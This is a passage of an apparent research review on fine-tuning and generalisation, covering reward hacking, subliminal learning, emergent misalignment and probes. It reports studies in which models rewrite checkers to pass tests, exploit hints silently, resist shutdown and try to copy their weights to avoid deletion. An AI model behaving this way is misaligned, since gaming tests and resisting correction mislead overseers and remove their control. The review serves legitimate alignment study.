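1. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the problem) that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. A judge model classified 28% of the solutions as hacks.
2. For each problem, the researchers sampled ten solutions and picked one at random from those that were not hacks. This left 146 examples.
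3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same examples with the prompt still in place.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the prompt in place hacked less than the original model, as expected after training on honest programs, but the copy trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than the original.

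The reasoning traces suggest why. In half of them the model mentions the test cases, in 32% it states an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it points out that one test is wrong. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gives 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model notices the error and considers whether to "build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". It then decides to write the correct logic first, and the filter kept the solution because the program returns the true minimum. With the system prompt removed, the example shows a model thinking about how to get around a test without being asked to.

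Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner drew ten traces at random and described seven as innocent, one as borderline and two as suspicious. One of the suspicious traces includes a plan to return the first number instead of the largest in certain cases, to match a wrong test, but the program returns the largest anyway.

### Why honest endings did not cancel the effect

A model that matched the filtered data exactly would never hack, because none of the targets does. For hacking to rise, the model has to pick up the reasoning faster than it picks up the honest endings. Some invented counts, chosen to agree with the measured 28% and 32%, show how this could work. Suppose the model writes 100 solutions under the prompt that urges hacking:

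| Trace | Hacks | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| States an intention to pass the tests | 20 | 23 |
| Does not | 8 | 49 |

Filtering removes all 28 hacks but leaves much of the reasoning that went with hacking. Of the 72 remaining solutions, 23 (32%) still state the intention, down from 43% before filtering.

Now suppose that, without the prompt, the model states this intention in 5% of its traces, and that traces with and without the intention lead to a hack as often as in the table (47% and 14% of the time). Its hack rate is then about 16%. If fine-tuning raises the share of traces with the intention to 32% and changes nothing else, the hack rate rises to about 24%. The honest endings lower the hack rate, and would cancel this increase if they made each kind of trace about 36% less likely to lead to a hack.

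One reader of the post suggested that the model starts with much weaker habits for reasoning about these problems than for choosing what kind of program to write, so a small dataset changes its reasoning more than its programs. Another reader expected longer training to eventually bring the hack rate below its starting point. Both ideas are consistent with the calculation, but neither is an experimental result.

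The calculation also helps explain the results of training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. If a model states an intention to pass the tests in 60% of its traces, training it on data where only 32% of traces do so will make such traces rarer, and the honest solutions at the end of the traces will lower the hack rate further. In every model, however, training without the system prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

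### Objections to the experiment

Some readers suspected that hacks had slipped past the judge model. Azarbal replied that with only 146 examples, she could read many of them herself. She also searched the traces for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. Leftover hacks are therefore an unlikely explanation for the effect.

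The labels were perfect only with regard to hacking, though. One of the ten randomly drawn programs is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns four instead of zero for the list 0, 0, 1, 1, which is already sorted. This is an ordinary bug, which the filter was not designed to detect.

Another objection is that one of the post's comparisons makes the honest data look worse than it is. Training on honest solutions after removing the prompt that urged hacking produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt kept. But a model trained on hacks with the prompt can learn to hack only when told to. When the researchers removed the prompt from both datasets, the hacks produced more hacking than the honest solutions did.

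The post also says that the training and test problems come from the same distribution. A reader pointed out that the researchers filtered the responses in training but not in the test. The problems do match, but the training targets are responses that the model would seldom write to the training prompts. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses this mismatch and uses it as a remedy.

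The most useful missing experiment is a training run on the programs alone, without their traces, which would show whether the programs or the traces cause the rise in hacking. Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative. She also predicted that halving the number of traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, takes the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that lead to a rewarded output. The result doesn't establish that, because the training targets themselves mention passing tests, and a model could learn to do the same by imitation. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry that any procedure that leads a model to reason more about hacking might make it hack more, even if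 the check on the outcome is perfect.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Azarbal made different predictions for GPT-4o-mini and the other models to account for another possible cause, subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can pass a preference to a copy of itself through data unrelated to the preference. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any references to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to choose owls.

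*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the model's internal state. The system prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector $v$ to that state, and the student learns to add a similar vector.

A simplified model with one layer shows how numbers can carry the vector. Let $h$ be the student's internal state, $Wh$ its scores for the possible next tokens, and $p$ the probabilities that follow from those scores. The teacher's scores are $W(h+v)$. If $v$ is small, training on the teacher's tokens pushes the student's state, on average, in the direction $W^\top \Sigma W v$, where $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The overlap between this push and $v$ is

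$$v^\top W^\top \Sigma W v = \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim p}\big[(Wv)_y\big] \geq 0.$$

Here $(Wv)_y$ is the amount by which $v$ changes the score of token $y$. The overlap is positive unless $v$ changes every token's score equally. If the owl vector makes some numbers slightly more likely than others, training on those numbers moves the student towards the owl vector. This also raises the score of "owl" when someone asks about animals. Training a model with different weights on the same numbers moves it in a direction that may have nothing to do with owls.

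The experiments fit this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a teacher with no system prompt was enough to pass the preference on. Of the 16 animals they tried, raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had vectors that could not change the model's stated favourite, and preferences for these four did not transfer. Vectors from one model were also much less useful for predicting another model's numbers.

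The effect is sensitive to the training method and the prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. It was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. After one LoRA run, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences transferred only under low-rank training.

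Training on numbers can change a model's stated preferences even without a teacher to generate them. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started from numbers drawn uniformly at random. They estimated how far training on each number would push a model towards naming a chosen animal, such as the elephant, and used these estimates to decide which numbers to leave out of the loss. This changed the animal that the model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model.

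Subliminal learning could therefore have contributed to the hacking in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote its own training data under a prompt that urged hacking. It can't easily explain why the same data led to more hacking in the other models when the prompt was missing, since subliminal learning rarely passes between different models. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner conclude that the increase in hacking is not purely subliminal, but that a subliminal part might explain why it was largest in GPT-4o-mini. The size of that part is unknown, and the findings about low-rank training don't settle it because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

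### When a few hacks pass the filter

Azarbal and her colleagues checked their data by hand, but most developers rely on an automatic test. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when that test accepts hacks. The task is an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the program that checks the answer. It has to return both files, so it can rewrite the check or change the puzzle. The researchers kept a separate check against the original puzzle, so they could identify exactly which passing solutions were hacks.

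The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. They had not prompted o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered data, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

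After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked, so testing them at that point would have revealed little wrong. Hacking appeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80% to 90% in training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model had learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. The trace from the trained Qwen2.5-7B model contains a claim that an exhaustive search of simple combinations has failed, followed by a plan to make the checking function return "true" for any answer. The model then makes that change. The hack wasn't the only way to pass, because the puzzle has a solution, 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6.

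A rare habit can spread so fast because each batch contains many attempts. The reinforcement learning used batches of 32 problems with eight attempts at each, so a model that hacks on 1.2% of attempts produces about three hacks per batch. A model that hacks once in a million attempts will probably not produce any in 100 batches, which leaves training no hacks to reinforce. The strength of the reinforcement also depends on how many attempts at the same problem succeed, because the algorithm scores each attempt against the others in units of their standard deviation. A hack that is the only success among eight attempts scores $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$, while each success in a group with six successes scores about 0.6. Training therefore reinforces hacking especially strongly in a model that hacks mainly on puzzles it can't solve, as o4-mini did.

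Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all after the same training, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether the small models had simply seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 solutions each and varied the share of hacks. After reinforcement learning, the hack rates were roughly as follows:

| Model | 5% hacks in fine-tuning data | 10% or 20% |
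|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

A larger share of hacks in the training data also made hacking start earlier in all three models. The share seems to matter more than the number of hacks. Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on 100 hacks among 2,000 solutions than after nearly 200 among 15,599, although the smaller set also meant fewer training steps.

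The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, so fine-tuning is not the only source of the habit. Its rate was about 60%, higher than any of its rates in the table. Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may reduce hacking in a model that would find the hack anyway. Fine-tuning also influenced which hack a model used. After reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained on o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the check.

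When the researchers removed every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout. This is the best evidence that the hacks in the data caused the later hacking. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than in any other condition. Filtering on the true outcome was enough here, unlike in the experiment with GPT-4o-mini. One difference is that no prompt had led o4-mini to discuss special cases throughout its honest traces.

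The hacking also spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after both stages of training. In most of these hacks, the model wrote the expected outputs into the program instead of rewriting the check. A judge model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes a related result, in which fine-tuning a student model on the outputs of a teacher that had learned to exploit loopholes increased the student's cheating.

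### Reasoning that the answer ignores

Fine-tuning on traces can also fail in the opposite way, when a model learns to write good reasoning and good answers without using the reasoning to reach the answers. The second term of the loss, $-\log p(a \mid x, r)$, is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct answer given the question and the trace. If a model can predict the answer from the question alone, it can make this term small without using the trace.

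Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, found this in small models trained to explain their answers to common-sense questions. They first read 100 explanations from GPT-3, the kind of text developers use to train smaller models. Of these, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Another model, asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, wrote that the back is a body part, not a fruit, and concluded that they would not. The answer is right, but a student model can't learn from this example how the explanation leads to it.

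They then fine-tuned students with 3 billion parameters to write an explanation followed by an answer. To test whether the answer depended on the explanation, they replaced half of the explanation's tokens at random and had the student generate the answer. A student trained on explanations written by people lost as little as 1.1% in accuracy on a set of five-choice questions. Such a small drop means that its answers mostly didn't depend on its explanations. A large drop would have been harder to interpret, because garbled text might reduce accuracy for other reasons. This student was also slightly more accurate than the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts from question to answer, like the word cues in natural language inference. Larger students were more accurate, and their answers depended less on their explanations.

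Their remedy adds examples in which the teacher writes an explanation for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when it receives that explanation. The same question now has different answers depending on the explanation, so a student that uses only the question can't fit the data. The loss on these examples covers only the answer, and a keyword marks them so that the student doesn't learn to write false explanations. Students trained this way relied more on their explanations and were about as accurate as before.

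Leaving the trace out of the data altogether has its own cost. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They scored it from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to speaking and staying silent:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.536 |
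| Fine-tuned on decisions alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |

Fine-tuning on the decisions gave the better decisions but made the model worse when it reasoned first. Mendi and Bent also tried keeping the model's own traces in the data while applying the loss only to the final decision. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases but decided no better than before. They had kept only traces that led to the right decision, so the data contained only cases the model could already handle. Outcome filtering in general has this limit, because a problem contributes no examples if every sampled solution fails.

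A trace can also leave out the real reason for an answer. Scale Labs describes verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt has influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers matching such hints. Afterwards, 88% of responses from a model without this fine-tuning exploited a hint without mentioning it, compared with 6% from the model that had it. The measure counts only unmentioned hacks, so a model could also score well by exploiting the hints openly.

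## Targets the model believes to be wrong

Fine-tuning data can contain answers that the model would reject. The trainer's answer key may have mistakes, or the world may have changed since pretraining. This differs from training a model on facts it hasn't learned, because the model already has an answer and the target contradicts it.

A model can fit a target it believes to be wrong either by changing what it represents as true, so that the target becomes its own answer, or by keeping its old answer internally and learning to give answers it rejects. Both changes can produce the same outputs and the same loss, but the second isn't tied to any topic, so it can spread to questions unrelated to the training data.

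### Why the general change can be the easier one

A small extension of the two-weight example shows how training can favour the second change. Let $f_i$ be the log-odds that a model gives the target on question $i$ instead of its own answer:

$$f_i = -B + b_i + c.$$

Here $B$ is the strength of the model's initial disbelief, $b_i$ is a change of belief about that question alone, and $c$ is a tendency to give rejected answers on any question. Both $b_i$ and $c$ start at zero. With $N$ questions about unrelated facts, each $b_i$ receives a gradient from one question and $c$ receives a gradient from all of them, so $c$ grows $N$ times as fast. If training stops when every $f_i$ reaches $F$, then

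$$c = \frac{N}{N+1}(B+F).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, the model initially gives each target a probability of 0.7% ($B = 5$), and training stops when that probability reaches 95% ($F = 3$). The log-odds have to rise by 8, and $c$ supplies 7.99 of that. If the targets had started at 27% ($B = 1$), $c$ would have supplied only about 4. Stronger disbelief therefore produces a larger general change. If all 1,000 questions concern the same fact, a single change of belief raises the log-odds of every target, and belief and $c$ each supply half of the rise.

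A real network has no ready-made $c$, and its features differ in how easily training can change them. The calculation also does not explain why a model would recommend crimes after learning to give arithmetic answers it believes to be wrong.

### Answers of increasing wrongness

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect depends on disbelief. They used questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, none of which call for harmful content. They told a model to answer incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For one arithmetic problem whose answer is 108, a mildly wrong solution gave 110. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, the answers ranged from Madrid to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico".

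They fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately and measured its beliefs in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test in which the model assigned probabilities to the true answer and to one wrong answer from each level. The second was a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to score how strongly the model represents a statement as true.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked open-ended questions unrelated to the training topics and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful or unethical. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest mathematics errors and more than 60% after training on the most extreme ones. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in magnitude on one set of questions and above 0.7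 on another. Training on correct answers left misalignment at its original rate, and the models kept most of their general knowledge.

The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers to new questions in the training subjects, but still preferred the true answer in the multiple-choice test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. However, the models had trained on written answers, not on choosing letters, so the change of format may explain some of the inconsistency. The truth probe also gave a less clear result, because the trained kind of wrong answer became harder to tell from the truth.

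The answers the model disbelieved most were also the strangest, so this experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of absurdity. A model trained on absurd claims about the Eiffel Tower, for example, may learn to write nonsense rather than to lie.

### When the trainer thinks the labels are right

Few trainers would knowingly train on answers like these, but many update models with new facts. If a fact has changed, the correct new answer contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Therefore, a trainer who is sure of the labels may be training the model to say something it represents as false.

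Villegas-Suarez and colleagues approximated this case by teaching the model one false claim at a time, for example that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. They chose 12 facts for which the model strongly favoured the truth and wrote two datasets for each. For the "instructed" dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer according to the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" dataset, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true and what followed from it. The researchers removed both prompts before fine-tuning, so the model saw only questions and answers.

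With the instructed data, misalignment was higher when the truth probe still favoured the true fact more strongly after training. The correlation was 0.96, although a fact about Pluto didn't fit the pattern. The immersive data led the model to believe the false claims more and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment tended to be lower after immersive training even when the model's remaining belief in the truth was the same, so belief alone does not determine how much misalignment results.

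The system prompts may provide another explanation. The model wrote its own training answers, in one case while playing a model that answers incorrectly. The experiments with owls and lists of numbers showed that a copy of a model can pick up such a role from text alone. Having a different model write the answers would help separate this effect from the effect of belief.

The experiment also used false facts as a stand-in for true updates. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded events from after the model's training data ended, because the model had no earlier belief about them to overturn. They did not train any model on a true answer that it rejected, which is the situation a careful trainer would face. The immersive result suggests that such a trainer should explain what changed and what followed, then check whether the model believes the new fact as well as being able to state it.

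Screening the data would not have helped. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset as harmful, compared with 76% in a dataset of bad medical advice. A method based on the model's internal state detected that the facts were false but did not identify which version would cause more misalignment.

An answer key with occasional mistakes is a milder case. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on different mixtures of correct and incorrect data. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp fall in GPT-4o's performance and safety with 10% incorrect data. An answer key with 1% errors is well below these levels, though neither study shows that 1%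 is safe.

Subtle errors are the most likely to survive checking, but the evidence on how much misalignment they cause conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, the opposite of the trend in *Knowingly Wrong*. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which they counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. How subtle an error seems to a human is also a poor measure of whether the model believes it, since GPT-4o had written the subtle errors on request and may have recognised them easily.

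### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues discovered the broader effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

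Their control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The targets were the same, so the difference had to come from the prompts. Writing insecure code is helpful when a security teacher requests it, but careless or malicious when an assistant puts it in an ordinary program without telling the user. In the calculation above, the request lowers $B$, because a helpful model is already fairly willing to write the target.

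*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when the questions included a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same remark, and GPT-4o trained on the requested insecure code showed only 0.3%. Asking for the insecure code openly had greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1, but some of it remained and appeared when the prompt resembled the training data.

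Two studies looked for the request's influence on the gradients. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients for identical code under the two kinds of request and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. But Giordani had first subtracted the average gradient, which tends to push two groups to opposite sides of zero even if they were originally similar. Nadaf measured how far the first training step moved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Unrequested code moved it only about 7% further than requested code. After 375 steps, the models trained on requested code gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on unrequested code (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%), so the original control result did not reproduce in this smaller model.

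### Demonstrations of harmless cheating

Insecure code can hurt someone, so a model might connect it with other harmful behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that connection. They filtered out dialogues with dishonest or dangerous content. In the 1,073 training dialogues, a user asks for something like an email or a short function and explains how they will grade it, for example by checking for polite phrases. The assistant writes a poor response that scores well.

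After training, GPT-4.1 cheated in new ways, preferring graders who would overlook poor work and trying to hack a chess program in 94% of games. It also fantasised about dictatorship and tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice, but it resisted shutdown more often in some tests. Training on the programming hacks alone did not cause broad misalignment. This may be because, by the calculation with $b_i$ and $c$, a general tendency has more advantage over separate local changes when the examples have less in common.

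Another experiment tested whether hacking spreads from tasks where it causes minor harm to tasks where it causes serious harm. The researchers used a language model to write 8,993 tasks, each with an explanation of how the score would be calculated and a statement making clear that the hack was forbidden. In one task, a drone searches a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot it finds. It can raise its score by starting new fires with a welding torch and then deleting the torch from its log. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the highest-scoring responses to about 750 tasks whose hacks caused only minor harm. On tasks where hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight, the model's rate of successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%.

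That rise could come from a narrower change than the one Taylor and colleagues observed. Every target in the training data achieved the highest available score, so the examples were equally consistent with "get the highest score" and "get the highest score if little harm results". The test tasks had the same structure as the training tasks, so a model that had learned only to get the highest score would hack them too.

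In all these experiments, the researchers chose bad targets on purpose. A model that writes insecure code after training on insecure code has learned the behavior in its examples rather than an unexpected shortcut. The experiments are still relevant to desired targets because they show that a target's effect depends on how it fits with what the model already represents and can reach far beyond the target's topic. Correct answers, secure code and good advice served as controls and caused little or no misalignment, so there is no reason to expect misalignment from correct targets that the model accepts.

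### The character explanation

The most influential explanation for the spread is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of whom are more likely than others to give a bad answer. Training can make that answer more likely by making those characters more prominent, which also makes everything else they tend to say more likely.

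This also explains the control. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that it should write as a careful assistant instead of a malicious one. The careful assistant adds an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, and after $n$ programs they are

$$\frac{50^n}{999}.$$

Two flawed programs are enough to make the malicious character 2.5 times as likely as the careful one. If users ask for the flaws, both characters write them, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation and needs many more examples, but the same difference in likelihood pushes the model toward the malicious character.

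Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on incorrect data. One feature that became more active, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the misalignment, which makes sense if the model could still play the helpful character.

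Later work found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced these features to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model on an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on incorrect answers.

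Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. The experiment ran the original model on the same text twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the directions in which its internal states differed. Removing those directions throughout training on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the recorded directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The removal may have blocked the model's ability to represent a bad adviser at all, leaving no narrow lesson to generalize.

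### Damage, imitation and similarity

Fine-tuning can damage a model generally, which may make all its answers worse. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late, after the models had learned on average 93% of the task, so stopping early could usually avoid it. However, they judged a stopping point safe if they found no statistically significant difference, and that test can miss small effects. Despite the title, overtraining alone can't explain the result, because they measured misalignment relative to models trained the same way on secure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, likewise found almost no effect in models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts.

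Giordani proposes a more specific kind of damage, in which fine-tuning wears away earlier alignment training and the model returns to its pretrained behaviour. In one example, the misaligned and pretrained models gave similar probabilities to a harmful response that the aligned model suppressed. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Their result rules out the loss of safety training as the main cause, but not the loss of the assistant's character, because that version had still learned to act as a helpful assistant.

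Imitation of style explains the evidence less well. The code was identical in Betley and colleagues' two datasets, so a model that copied only the code's style should have learned the same thing from both. Surface features do affect the amount of misalignment, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

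Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test question was from the training questions in the model's internal representation. After the training, models gave more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure is somewhat inflated because they reported the layer of each model where the relationship was strongest. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could use a model's internal state before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

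Li and colleagues found no such consistent relationship when they prompted a model to be evil, and they take this as evidence against the character explanation. It is good evidence against a single evil character that takes over every conversation, but fine-tuning could also teach a model to adopt a character only in some contexts, as it did when GPT-4.1 became misaligned after a remark about a class. Similarity predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it doesn't by itself explain why insecure code should lead to praise for Nazis instead of just more bad code. Explaining that still requires some link between the two inside the model.

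That link may not be the same for every dataset. Li and colleagues took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code more often express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often give harmful recommendations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that a model trained on insecure code becomes worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent, so the training may both shift the model's character and damage its ability to portray characters. Domingues and colleagues point out that the competing explanations rest on different combinations of models, data and training methods,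 so they cannot be tested against one another with existing results.

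## How to tell which route a model has learned

A model can achieve a low training loss and a good score on an in-distribution test by many routes, so researchers need other evidence to tell which one it has learned. They can test the model on unusual inputs, examine its internal state, train it further or ask it to explain itself.

### Cases where the routes disagree

The most direct test uses inputs for which the candidate routes give different outputs. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customers' messages into urgent and routine. In the training data, customers with urgent problems always wrote "as soon as possible" and nobody else did. The model may have learned to judge what a message is about, or only to look for the phrase. Two new messages separate these routes:

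| Message | Label by meaning | Label by phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Water is pouring through the ceiling onto our servers. | urgent | routine |
| Please send me your new brochure as soon as possible. | routine | urgent |

The test needs both messages, because a model that called everything urgent would get the first one right. It also needs many pairs, since a model may follow the phrase only some of the time. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 independently chosen pairs, its error rate on pairs of that kind is probably below 1%. HANS applies the same method to natural language inference. The 100 runs of BERT show why developers should test the model they plan to use.

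A perfect score shows that the model isn't relying on the phrase alone, but it doesn't prove that the model judges what messages mean. The model might look for words that suggest damage, such as "water" and "ceiling". That rule would label both messages correctly, but it would also mark "The water leak is fixed, thanks for your help" as urgent. Behavioural tests can eliminate only the routes that people think to test for.

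Sometimes no behavioural test can show which route a model has learned. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks of noisy units, one with loops and one a simple chain. For every input, both networks have the same output probabilities after two steps, so recording only that output can't tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit as well distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

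A developer who cares only about outputs can ignore a difference like that one. Evidence from inside the model would be most useful in the harder cases, where inputs are too rare to turn up in testing or where nobody can check the answers, as in the vault with the diamond.

### Linear probes and quirky models

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the activations $h$ from one layer and computes a score

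$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the score is high for, say, true statements and low for false ones, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. If the probe works on new examples, the layer contains the information in an easily read form, but the model may not use it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can recover the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which made 96 "quirky" models. The training targets were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

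The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder version, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Probes that followed Bob's answers would have had an AUC of 0.53, and probes trained on the truth would have had about 0.87. The best kind reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the first figure to the second.

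Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the wrong answer that the model was about to give. Alice's answers are always correct, so training labels from her prompts fit a probe for the truth and a probe for the model's upcoming answer equally well. The probe therefore has the same problem as the model it examines. If people supply the labels, a probe could also learn to predict what a person would believe, as the human simulator does.

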